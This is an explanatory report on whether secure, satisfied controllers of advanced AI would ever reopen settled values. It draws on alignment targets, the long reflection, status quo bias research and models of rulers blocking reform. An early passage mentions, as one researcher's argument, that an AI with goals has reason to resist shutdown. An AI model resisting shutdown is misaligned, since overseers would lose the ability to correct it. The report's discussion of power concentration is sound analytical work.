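# Would the secure controllers of advanced AI ever reopen settled values?

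## What would be left for later, and who would have to reopen it?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. Choosing those aims for a very capable system is hard, because a full answer would cover what makes a life go well, whose interests count and how to weigh them against each other, and philosophers still disagree about all of these. Some researchers and companies therefore favour a minimal alignment target for the first transformative AI systems. This is a modest aim, such as following instructions and avoiding catastrophe, that leaves the deeper questions for later.

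The plan works only if somebody comes back to those questions. By then the people who control AI may be rich, safe and fairly content with how things turned out. A serious debate about values could upset arrangements that suit them, so they might not hold one.

### Modest aims for the first systems

The leading minimal target is instruction-following. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Seth Herd expects it to be the main aim of the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) for four reasons. It is the default if time is short. It lets the builders control what they build. It makes the system easier to correct, so the builders don't have to get everything right on the first real attempt. They can also instruct the system to be honest and to help with its own alignment. Herd's earlier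 essay, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), adds that with this aim, developers don't have to specify human values precisely and stably enough for a machine to act on them.

The researcher Max Harms would narrow the target further. In an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms proposed training AI to have deference to human control as its only objective, with no moral values. He argued that any other goal gives a system some reason to resist shutdown.

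Companies take a messier approach. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, states a modest aim for the transition as a whole, which is that humanity avoid "irrecoverable mistakes", not that it get everything right. Anthropic also wants Claude to be ethical in its daily conduct, which is much more than Harms would ask for. But the blogger Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage in which the company hopes Claude can do this as decent people do, without first resolving the difficult philosophical questions, so those questions stay open here too.

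Herd sees instruction-following as a stepping stone. It has to be good enough for people to use the resulting AI to solve value alignment, that is, to build systems that pursue good values in their own right. But as Herd partly acknowledges, the people who will choose the alignment target have an extra motive to believe in instruction-following, because it lets them keep control, and moving on to value alignment would mean giving some of that control up.

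### What stays undecided

Some of the postponed questions that sound remote have large practical consequences. One is the moral status of digital minds, or whether AI systems can have interests that people ought to respect. If they can, an economy that runs on AI labour would look very different. Another is population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people with different qualities of life. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a conversation in which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that near-copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so that the best future holds a rich variety of lives. On a view that simply adds up happiness, the best future might instead repeat the single best life as often as resources allow, and a civilisation cannot use the same resources for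 both.

Questions about space would also be left for later. The philosopher Toby Ord, talking to Andy Fitch in 2020 about his book *The Precipice*, mentioned how to govern a growing number of planets, whether humans should change their bodies in many different directions or keep some qualities in common, and whether separate civilisations would need a constitution to keep them from war. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces MacAskill's suggestion to divide the universe equally among ten billion living people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. Anyone who already held most of the galaxies would presumably object to sharing them. MacAskill had a different concern. He thought the result would be pretty good but maybe not the best available, since if some moral view is correct, a lot of people might miss it.

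### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill use the term "the long reflection" for a proposed period of safety in which people work out what is of value before they take irreversible steps. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord places it second in a three-phase strategy. Humanity first makes itself secure against extinction and similar disasters, then reflects on the best use of its future, and only then tries to achieve it.

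Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. In another interview that year, he said to "punt" the question of where society should be going, and suggested perhaps a million years. Ord guessed centuries. Life would carry on in the meantime. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Ord writes that people need only be confident in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each irreversible step.

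In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2026) now treats the long reflection as one possible form of a broader idea, viatopia. A viatopia is an intermediate society that has not reached the best future, and may not know what it would look like, but is well placed to get close to it. More exactly, he defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He now doubts that the reflection has to take long, because superintelligent systems could do a great deal of thinking in a short time. His provisional list of conditions for a viatopia includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, collective deliberation in which better arguments win out, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn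 these structures.

Neither philosopher says much about who would convene the long reflection. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was adopting "the perspective of humanity", asking what the species would do if it acted as a single coordinated agent. In the interview with Fitch, the reflection is a public conversation that people could join if they wished. When the interviewer Arden Koehler asked whether it might just look like politics, Ord agreed that present public debate falls far short of what he means. He also predicted that the subject would stay quiet for a while and might become "fiercely fought over" once people realised they could put their answers into practice.

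The viatopia essay lists conditions but assigns nobody the job of bringing them about. One reader complained in the comments about its ambiguous use of "we", which seems fair. In a later conversation with Wiblin, MacAskill leaves open how widely to distribute power, when to make the major decisions and by what process. He likes the precedent of the American Constitutional Convention, which on his reading fixed a way of deliberating and left room to experiment. The nearest thing to an actual convening is a proposal in the 80,000 Hours transcript of that conversation. MacAskill wants an international convention to meet once an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) has begun, perhaps with a panel of eminent scientists to declare that it has. But that convention would meet while the danger was still present, among parties who still had reason to fear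 one another, whereas the long reflection would come after the danger had passed.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, raised a related objection years earlier, which MichaelA quotes at length. Gloor was responding to the argument that humanity should concentrate on surviving and leave ethics to its descendants, who will know more. Gloor answered that if philosophically sophisticated altruists who are willing to change course end up running the future, most of the bad futures have already been avoided. The argument assumes that such people will be in charge, which is a large part of what is uncertain.

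### Who the controllers might be

In this report, controllers are the people or bodies whose instructions the most powerful AI systems follow, whether a company, a government, a small group or one person. Controllers are satisfied when they have abundance, face no serious threat to their position and on the whole like the existing arrangements. Settled values are the aims and rules that actually guide AI systems and institutions after the transition to advanced AI, whether or not anyone chose them after reflection, so a stopgap can become a settled value if nobody replaces it.

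Reopening means convening a deliberation with real power to change settled values, not a consultation that the controllers can ignore. Lock-in means that values or institutions have become so stable that later people cannot realistically change them. Advanced AI might make lock-in much easier to bring about. Values can be settled without being locked in if people could still change them but don't.

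As of late 2026, the plausible controllers are the leading AI companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the governments of the United States and China, a coalition of states, or a single person leading one of these. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* warns that a privately built AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance, and that a chief executive with such a system might outwit the board or ignore it. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to any one country. He told Wiblin that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to all do so.

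None of these candidates is satisfied yet. Anthropic justifies building a technology it considers dangerous on the grounds that competitors would otherwise lead its development. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, MacAskill objects to a pause in training partly because Meta, xAI and China would use it to catch up. States are still competing too. In November 2026, a Forethought podcast discussed whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space. So the doubt is about a situation that does not exist and may never exist.

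MacAskill (2025) argues in *How to make the future better* that superintelligence structurally tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon loses its economic value, those who can spend the most on computing get the best thinking, and the whole economy and the armed forces could in principle be aligned to one person. Strikes and mutinies, which have forced many rulers to change course, would then be much less effective.

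### The doubt, step by step

The argument runs as follows.

1. The controllers are secure.
2. Present arrangements favour them.
3. A real deliberation could change those arrangements.
4. Nobody else can compel the controllers to hold one.
5. So nobody convenes it.

As it stands, 5 does not follow. People often do things that nobody compels them to do, even things that leave them worse off. The argument needs a further assumption about motive, namely that secure and favoured people, left to themselves, will not start a process they might lose by. Psychological research on why people stick with what they have bears on this assumption, as do the historical cases in which secure rulers consulted their subjects or reopened a settled question anyway, and the view that security makes people more curious and generous.

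Premise 1 is mostly a forecast about technology. We can't tell from history whether it will come true, but we can learn from past elites who shared power how much it would matter. If they did so mainly when they feared revolt, secure controllers would lack the usual reason to reform.

Evidence about rulers who depend on only a few supporters bears on premise 2, because it shows who gains from such arrangements. Work on incumbents who block beneficial changes for fear of losing their place bears on premise 3. Abundance complicates this premise. Eric Drexler argues, according to MacAskill's summary in a note to the Forethought essay, that for most people getting some share of an AI-driven boom matters far more than getting a larger one. If the controllers agree, a debate about how to divide the galaxies may not frighten them much. But some questions aren't about shares. The controllers could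 lose their workforce if digital minds were found to have rights, or their position if it were found that nobody should hold so much power.

People alive now can do more about premise 4 than about the other premises. States that live on oil revenue are a test of what happens when a government does not need its people's taxes, and surveys and past public debates give some idea of whether a comfortable public would ask for a deliberation. Rules made while several parties still have bargaining power might make the premise false.

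### Forbidding, ignoring and never getting round to it

People who share the doubt often run together three claims about what satisfied controllers would do.

The controllers might forbid deliberation, as in the dystopia Ord describes, where a small number of people live well, oppress everyone else and use surveillance and lie detection to keep things that way. But forbidding deliberation takes continual effort and suggests that the rulers still think talk could hurt them, which doesn't quite fit the premise that they are secure.

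The controllers might hold a deliberation and not obey it. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave a mild example from a democracy, the Welsh commissioner for future generations, who had no binding power at the time. Ord could not tell whether such an office is a first step towards real representation or a token that weakens pressure from critics. Under the definitions above, satisfied controllers could run such consultations every year and never reopen anything.

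The controllers might also never get round to reopening settled values, even if nobody bans or rigs the debate, because there is always something more pleasant or more pressing to do. Ord describes a future in which humanity follows a bad path for millions of years and never turns back, though it could at any point. He doesn't class this as an existential catastrophe, because no single moment destroys humanity's potential. MacAskill's remarks to Wiblin suggest one way such a future could come about. He thinks people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, because such reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin added that the powerful stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas.

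Each claim calls for a different remedy. Free speech protects against a ban but not against a consultation whose results the controllers shelve. Those results would need binding force. A fixed date and an official with a duty to call the meeting might prevent neglect. Neglect is also the hardest of the three to test against history, because bans and sham consultations produce decrees, petitions and memoirs, while a meeting that nobody thought of calling produces no documents.

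## Why might people who are doing well decline to reconsider?

Economists and psychologists have measured how often people keep what they have when they could easily choose again. Status quo bias is a stronger preference for an existing arrangement than its merits and the trouble or expense of changing it can explain. Even without this bias, satisfied controllers would have many selfish reasons to keep most of their arrangements. If they have the bias, they might also keep arrangements that benefit them little and that they would never have chosen from a set of alternatives.

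### The pull of whatever is in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for the bias by giving 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students were told they had inherited cash. Others were told they had inherited a portfolio with much of the money already in one of the four, and that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant. No student saw both versions, so a difference between the groups' choices shows the effect of already holding one of the investments.

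An option was usually most popular when it was the current arrangement and least popular when something else was. In another question, students split a road-safety budget between cars and highways. When the question mentioned no existing split, 18% gave 70% of the money to cars, compared with 52% when that split was already in place.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser then pooled the answers and fitted two lines. If N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is in place, then:

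- share choosing it when it is the current arrangement = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share choosing it when something else is current = 0.83N

People choose as if 17% of them always keep the current option and the rest decide on the merits. An option that would get half the votes in a new choice between two gets about 59% if it is already in place. Among four equally popular options, the current one gets about 38% and each rival about 21%. Even an option that only a tenth of people would newly choose can come narrowly first out of four if it is already in place. Unpopular options therefore gain the most from being in place, which is a problem if some settled values began as stopgaps. But the bias was weaker where people had a strong preference, and controllers may have strong preferences about how AI systems behave.

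The students had nothing at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Harvard employees could switch health plans, but only about 3% did in a typical year. They might just have liked their plans, so better evidence comes from comparing them with new employees of the same age, who had no plan to keep. Among people aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old standard Blue Cross plan, compared with 12% of the newest enrollees. Some of that gap may be sensible, since the old plan let people keep their own doctor. Many of the same people moved to a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan when one appeared, so they would accept a change to something similar. A later experiment, *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, also suggests that the bias may depend on how dissimilar the options are. If big differences make it stronger, a proposal to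 rethink the treatment of digital minds would face more status quo bias than a proposal to adjust a rule.

The pension data are weaker evidence. In a large American pension scheme for teachers, only 28% of the members surveyed had ever changed how they split their contributions between bonds and shares, though changing was free. But new members split their money in much the same way as old ones, so it's hard to tell habit from preference. Still, only one in three members thought their first choice had been an informed one, and very few had any particular reason for leaving it alone.

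Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, a preregistered study with two online samples of just over 300 people each. The bias appeared in the questions about the safety budget, the inheritance and a choice between college jobs, but mostly not in the one about the colour of a new car. They point out that changing a colour has almost no downside and holds no surprises, whereas people who imagine changing jobs may think of moving house and losing friends even if the question doesn't mention it. If so, part of what looks like bias is a reasonable guess about the downsides of change. Reopening settled values would have larger and less predictable consequences than changing a car's colour, so one would expect controllers to hesitate, and some of that hesitation would be justified.

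Xiao and colleagues also cite research that links good moods to a stronger status quo bias, perhaps because people in a good mood want it to last. This is the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of contentment, although a mood in an experiment is a poor model of decades of comfort.

The experiments may even understate the problem of neglect, because the experimenters always showed people the alternatives and asked them to choose. In ordinary life, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser note, somebody first has to notice that there is a decision to make. Controllers who are never shown alternatives to their values may therefore fail to reconsider them even without a bias toward the status quo.

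### Losses against gains

The best-known explanation of the bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If losses count λ times as much as gains, a person values an even chance of gaining G or losing L at ½G − ½λL, and accepts it only if G is greater than λL. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, put λ at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. Someone with a λ of 2 would turn down an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 10, though it would leave them 2.5 better off on average.

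They connect this to the endowment effect: people often demand much more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. At Cornell University, researchers gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let everybody trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half the mugs, or 11, should have been sold to students who valued them more. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The typical owner wanted at least $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.75. A few minutes earlier, the same students had traded tokens with a fixed cash value just as theory predicts, so they understood the market.

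A second experiment, at Simon Fraser University, separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to spend. Some students owned a mug and said what price they would accept for it. Others owned nothing and chose, at each price, between a mug and the cash. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the owners wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the choosers would take $3.12 instead of one. In a related study, students who had been given a pen were more than twice as likely as the others to choose a pen over two chocolate bars, but they did not rate pens as more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owning something mainly makes it more painful to give up. By the same reasoning, controllers could be reluctant to give up their arrangements even if they did not admire them.

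Researchers still dispute how general loss aversion is. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), by the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker, argued that much of the evidence has a simpler explanation. Keeping the mug also means doing nothing, so the experiment may show inertia rather than a special weight on losses. Later work has mostly supported loss aversion but found limits to it. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), by Brown, Imai and colleagues, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient just under 2. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), by Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, studied more than 17,000 people and found that those with more knowledge and experience of what they were choosing were less loss averse, but still loss averse.

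On either reading, controllers will tend to keep their current values, but the remedy depends on which reading is right. Fixing a date for the meeting would solve much of the problem if the cause is inertia, but controllers who are loss averse could attend and still vote to keep what they have.

### Very rich people and their advisers

Findings about coffee mugs may not carry over to shares of the galaxies, and Kahneman and colleagues give their ratio only for small or moderate sums. Still, even a very rich person with ten houses can mind losing one. In the theory, people judge changes from a reference point, usually what they have now, and being rich doesn't remove that reference point.

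Loss aversion mainly affects things that people own for use, not goods they hold to sell, and this exception may matter more. Much of a very rich person's wealth is like a shopkeeper's stock, so controllers might trade away a good deal of it without much reluctance. But they use their position, and the deference that comes with it, every day. If so, they would find it easier to discuss how to divide resources than who should give the orders. This extrapolates from mugs and pens, though, and diminishing returns to wealth could easily outweigh the effect.

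Controllers would also seldom decide alone, but the evidence is mixed on whether professional advisers would correct them. Mrkva and colleagues found that expertise seems to weaken loss aversion. But Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a study in which doctors' views on surgery for lung cancer, like patients', depended on whether they read the odds of dying or the odds of surviving. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that people in organisations also stick to decisions to protect their reputations, because reversing a decision may suggest that it was a poor one to begin with. The advisers to satisfied controllers might well be the people who designed the settlement, or AI systems trained to serve it.

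Advisers could help the controllers reconsider by describing several sets of values without showing which one is in force. Samuelson and Zeckhauser raised a similar idea about the teachers' pension scheme, whose members received a yearly forecast based only on their current split of contributions. They wondered what would happen if the statement compared several splits without marking the member's own. It would be hard, though, to hide from the controllers which values they already live under.

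### Do winners come to think they deserve it?

The explanations so far assume that the controllers know other arrangements are possible and simply prefer their own. They might also come to believe that their own are right. According to system justification theory, which the psychologist John Jost and colleagues set out in *A Decade of System Justification Theory* (2004), people are motivated to see the social order they live under as fair and legitimate. The theory adds this motive to two more familiar ones, the wish to think well of oneself and of one's group. Xiao and colleagues list system justification among the possible sources of status quo bias, because someone who thinks the present order is fair has no reason to look for another.

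A card game gives more direct evidence about people who are doing well. Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019), in *It's Not Just How the Game Is Played, It's Whether You Win or Lose*, assigned players at random to positions with unequal chances of success. Winners were generally more likely than losers to call the game fair, even when the rules favoured them most heavily. These players had held their positions for minutes and owed them to chance. Controllers who had worked for decades to build safe AI, and had succeeded, would have a much more convincing and partly true justification for their position.

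Critics have concentrated on the theory's boldest claim, that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system more strongly than advantaged people do. Brandt (2013), in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?*, looked for this pattern in large surveys from the United States and many other countries and found no consistent sign of it. That result doesn't weaken the doubt about controllers, who are advantaged, but another criticism might. Pride, loyalty to their group and the supposed need to justify the system all lead people at the top to the same beliefs, so it is very hard to show that this need exists as a separate motive. Plain self-interest might explain everything. The motive may not matter much for predicting what controllers would do, but it does affect whether argument could persuade them. Showing that an arrangement is unfair can sometimes change the minds of people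 who sincerely believe it is fair, but not of people who support it only because they profit from it.

### When the gainers don't know who they are

A group in control could refuse to reopen settled values even if none of its members had any of these biases. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argue that governments so often fail to adopt reforms that would make their countries richer because people often know roughly how many will gain from a reform but not whether they themselves will.

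Suppose five controllers decide by majority vote whether to reopen settled values. Two know that they would gain 5 each. Of the other three, one would gain 5 and two would lose 4 each, but none knows which they would be. Each of the three therefore expects to lose 1, since (5 − 4 − 4) ÷ 3 = −1, and votes no. Reopening fails by three votes to two, although three of the five would gain and the group would be 7 better off.

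Nobody in this example is loss averse, and loss aversion would make the motion harder to pass. If the losses were 2 instead of 4, each doubtful controller would expect a gain of about 0.3, or (5 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3, and the motion would pass five to nothing. But if they counted losses double, each loss of 2 would feel like 4, and the motion would fail again.

Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a change that most of them turn out to dislike. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake can be corrected, because people find out how the change affected them and can vote to reverse it. But when people mistakenly reject a change, they don't learn how it would have affected them, so the next vote goes the same way. The controllers in the example could reject the change every year for a century and lose 7 each time.

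Fernandez and Rodrik illustrate the argument with trade reform. In South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the firmest defender of the new policies. These cases fit the model well, but they don't test it, because Fernandez and Rodrik chose them as examples of what needed explaining. In each case somebody with more power than the doubters imposed the reform, whereas, by assumption, nobody would have more power than the controllers.

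Five people do have options that a large electorate lacks. The model holds only if those who care most have no easy way to get what they want, and a small group can bargain. The two sure gainers could offer each of the others 1.5 for a yes vote. They would give up 4.5 of their 10, and each doubter's expected loss of 1 would become an expected gain of 0.5. A promise to compensate the losers afterwards is less reliable, since, as Fernandez and Rodrik point out, the winning majority would then have a reason to break it. Payment in advance avoids that problem, but it's hard to see what payment could compensate a controller for losing a position that money can't buy. The five could also study the disputed questions privately before committing to anything. If that showed who would gain, the vote in the example would pass three to two.

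Ciccone's 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, raises a serious objection to the general claim of a bias against reform. It uses Fernandez and Rodrik's own model to show that uncertainty can produce lasting reforms that people would have rejected had they known their own prospects. Workers who vote for an uncertain reform then pay to move into the sector that benefits, and once they have moved they want the reform to stay. People might adapt to new values in the same way, after a reopening that they would have refused had they foreseen what they would lose.

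Ciccone adds in a footnote that if people know nothing about their own prospects, only the overall spread of gains and losses, they vote for exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. In the example, each of the five would expect to gain 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4, and the vote would be unanimous. The reform fails because two people already know they will gain, and the other three have worked out what that leaves for them. So it would be better to hold the vote before anyone knows where they will end up.

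A single controller has nobody to outvote, so none of this applies to them. They face only the private gamble, with whatever loss aversion they have.

### Telling bias from a good reason

Controllers who decline to reopen settled values will presumably give reasons, and some of those reasons may be good. One way to check is the reversal test, which Ord and his fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for debates about human enhancement. Many people in those debates thought it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent. The test is to ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most say no, which commits them to the view that human intelligence is at or near the best possible level. That could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, since most levels could be improved by a change in one direction or the other. People who reject both changes owe an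 explanation, and if they have none, status quo bias is a likely cause.

Suppose AI systems run farms, and their controllers say it would be a mistake for the systems to give more weight to the animals' interests. If the controllers also deny that less weight would be an improvement, they need to explain why the present weight is about right. Bostrom and Ord consider several kinds of answer, and three of them apply here.

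One reason to leave something unchanged is that some process has already tuned it. Evolution has probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body, so there is good reason not to alter it. A rule that generations of people have tried out and corrected might earn similar trust, but a rule that a company wrote in a hurry while racing its competitors to build the first powerful systems would not.

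Another reason is the disruption that changing would cause. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though metric ones are better. Reopening settled values could revive old quarrels, which would be dangerous among parties with very powerful weapons. But people go through the transition once and keep the benefit, which would have to count for a lot over a very long future.

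Controllers could also appeal to risk, which is perhaps their best answer. A settlement that prevents war and protects minorities is very valuable, and a deliberation with real power might remove those protections. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. That's correct, but cautious people can reasonably conclude that the expected losses are larger when some of them would be permanent. This would justify exempting a few protections from the deliberation, but it's a much weaker argument for having no deliberation at all.

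The double reversal test is meant to take account of all these answers. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water is about to lower everybody's intelligence, and that people offset it with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison starts to vanish, and if people do nothing they will become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people should have welcomed the enhancement even without the poison.

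This thought experiment works less well for settled values. Suppose a fault in the AI systems was about to reduce the weight they gave to animals, and engineers added a correction. When the fault disappears, the correction will push the weight above its old level. Plenty of sensible people would remove the correction, because deleting a line of code feels like tidying up. It doesn't provoke the horror of poisoning a reservoir, which gives the thought experiment much of its force.

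The simple test has limits too. It applies only to things that can increase or decrease by degrees, and whether digital minds have moral standing may be a yes-or-no question. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. It also can't be applied directly to the reopening of values, because controllers who never reopen anything cannot do it less often. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

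Also, the reversal test detects only status quo bias, and a controller's judgment could be wrong in other ways. A controller who opposes giving other people more say over AI but favors giving them less would pass the test.

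## Do secure rulers block change, or have no reason to start it?

Controllers might also keep settled values closed because they fear that a deliberation would remove them from power. In the nineteenth century, some rulers opposed railways and factories for the same reason, even though these would have made their countries, and probably the rulers themselves, much richer. In the best-known economic model of this kind of opposition, a firmer hold on power does not always lead to more blocking.

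In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why a ruler would turn down economic growth, since a richer country can pay more tax. They argue that rulers do so because they fear a beneficial change will make them more likely to lose power, and they call this the political replacement effect.

### The ruler's choice

The model has one ruler and many citizens. In each period the citizens produce output A, and the ruler taxes a share of it. The ruler can allow an innovation that multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. The innovation could be a machine or a reform, such as courts that enforce contracts. Adopting it costs nothing. After the ruler decides, the citizens learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler and choose whether to do so. A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on, and the successor always adopts the innovation.

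The ruler's advantage over a rival is μ, which is large when political competition is weak. The number γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage the innovation would destroy. If the ruler allows the innovation, the cost of replacing them, as a fraction of output, is equally likely to be anywhere between μ − ½ and μ + ½. If the ruler refuses, the range is centred on γμ instead, so replacement usually costs more. The cost can be negative because citizens may be better off without an incompetent ruler.

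Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons why an innovation might weaken a ruler. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also make the next revolt harder to predict. A ruler who knows which regions are dangerous can station the army there, but after a big economic change the danger could come from anywhere, so the same army has to cover the whole country. Finally, the ruler may have survived because he or she suited the old conditions, which the innovation could change.

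Citizens who have the innovation remove the ruler only if the cost of doing so is below zero. Citizens who have been denied it remove the ruler if the cost is below α − 1, which is what they would gain from a successor who adopts it. The ruler's chance of keeping power is therefore:

- after allowing the innovation: ½ + μ
- after refusing it: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Either figure counts as 1 if it comes out above 1, and as 0 if it comes out below 0. The ruler allows the innovation when

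α × (chance of survival after allowing) ≥ (chance of survival after refusing).

The α on the left is there because a ruler who survives the change has a larger economy to tax. If refusing the change improves the ruler's odds of survival enough to outweigh the extra revenue, the ruler blocks it, even though it would have made the country richer. A promise from the citizens to compensate the ruler wouldn't help, since they could break it later.

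### The rulers in the middle

Suppose the innovation raises output by a tenth, so α is 1.1, and γ is 3. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survival if allowed | Survival if refused | Value of allowing | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fierce competition) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| 0.2 (partly secure) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
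| 0.5 (fully secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

The ruler who faces fierce competition has to innovate, because otherwise the citizens will probably replace them. The fully secure ruler can't lose power either way and innovates for the extra revenue. Only the partly secure ruler blocks change, because it would put a good position at risk. With these numbers, rulers block if their chance of surviving the change is between about 58% and 91%. The relationship is non-monotonic, meaning that more security first makes blocking more likely and then less likely.

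At the upper limit, a ruler who is certain to keep power by refusing a change will accept it only if the chance of surviving it is at least 1/α. This required chance rises as the ruler's gain shrinks, from 67% for a gain of a half to 91% for a gain of a tenth.

Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers may have income that depends on holding office and doesn't grow with the economy, such as rents from land worked by serfs. The more of this income they have, the more they lose with their position, and the more likely they are to block change. A foreign threat usually makes them less likely to block it, because a backward country is easier to invade.

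### Railways and revolution

According to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce, Europe's large countries industrialised at very different speeds. If British industrial output per person in 1900 is set at 100, Germany's output per person rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, Austria-Hungary's from 7 to 32, and Russia's from 6 to 20. By 1913, Britain had reached 115 and the United States 126.

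Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the differences to how secure the rulers were. American politicians faced strong competition and couldn't have blocked industry. In Britain, the House of Lords protected the landed aristocracy, which gave up power so gradually that it stayed influential for another century. It didn't resist industry, even though industry was bad for land values. The Prussian landowners, the Junkers, were suspicious of railways at first, but after the revolutions of 1848 they formed an alliance with industrialists that protected their position, and their opposition faded.

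The rulers of Russia and Austria had the power to block industry and, on this account, wanted to because their position was insecure. The clearest example is the Austrian emperor Francis I, who refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a short history of the Habsburg railways, reports that he turned down the banker Salomon Rothschild's application because he saw a danger to absolutism, and that his successor approved it. In Russia, Acemoglu and Robinson argue, Tsar Nicholas I held back development for similar reasons, and defeat in the Crimean War then forced his son to change course. Industry brought the unrest that the old elite had feared, ending in the revolution of 1905.

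After an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers industrialised quickly while maintaining tight control. They left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families close to the government and adopted a constitution that kept a small group in charge.

### What historians dispute

The Russian case is the weakest. Russia opened at least three railway lines under Nicholas, not just one, as Acemoglu and Robinson write. RailStaff's *History of Russian Railways* (2015) describes a short line that opened near St Petersburg in 1837 and another from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier. Nicholas approved the Warsaw line for military reasons, and it first carried troops to crush a rising in Hungary. The third and largest line ran from St Petersburg to Moscow and opened in 1851, before the Crimean War.

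Nicholas also seems to have been keener on railways than his ministers. According to *The First Main Line in Russia* (Levin, 2021), the finance minister thought a long line was centuries premature and warned that, for lack of coal, the engines would use up Russia's forests as fuel. Nicholas overruled the ministers in January 1842, citing the benefits to industry and trade. Westwood's review of Richard Haywood's 1969 book, *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia*, calls many of the objections worthy, since Russia had a harsh climate, good canals and little private capital. So some of the opposition came from ordinary caution about an expensive new technology. Haywood's later book, which his son quotes at length in The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855* (2025), argues that the Tsar himself led the modernisers.

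This doesn't show that Nicholas welcomed factories or an urban working class. Levin notes that Nicholas's government turned down several private offers to build the Moscow line, and that he insisted the state pay for it and keep it. That looks more like Japan's approach, in which the ruler adopts the technology but tries not to enrich rivals.

For Germany, the dispute is about timing and causes. In *Defensive Modernization*, Wegner (2014) points out that Prussia and Austria had fairly similar political systems before 1848, in which the nobility was in charge and no constitution limited the monarch, yet their economies were already diverging. Prussia had introduced freedom of business in 1810, and a customs union joined many of the German states in 1834, well before the alliance that Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise. Wegner argues that the German states were competing with one another, so their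 monarchs needed growth even when their nobles didn't. Reforming officials agreed to protect the nobles' property in return for freer markets, which they expected to undermine the nobles later.

Acemoglu and Robinson also think that Napoleonic reforms left German landowners with less to lose. A later paper by Acemoglu and colleagues makes the stronger claim that the French reforms helped to cause German industrialisation, but Kopsidis and Bromley (2015) challenge this in *The French revolution and German industrialization*. The economic historian John Komlos complicates the Austrian case by dating the start of modern growth there to the late 1820s, while Francis was still emperor.

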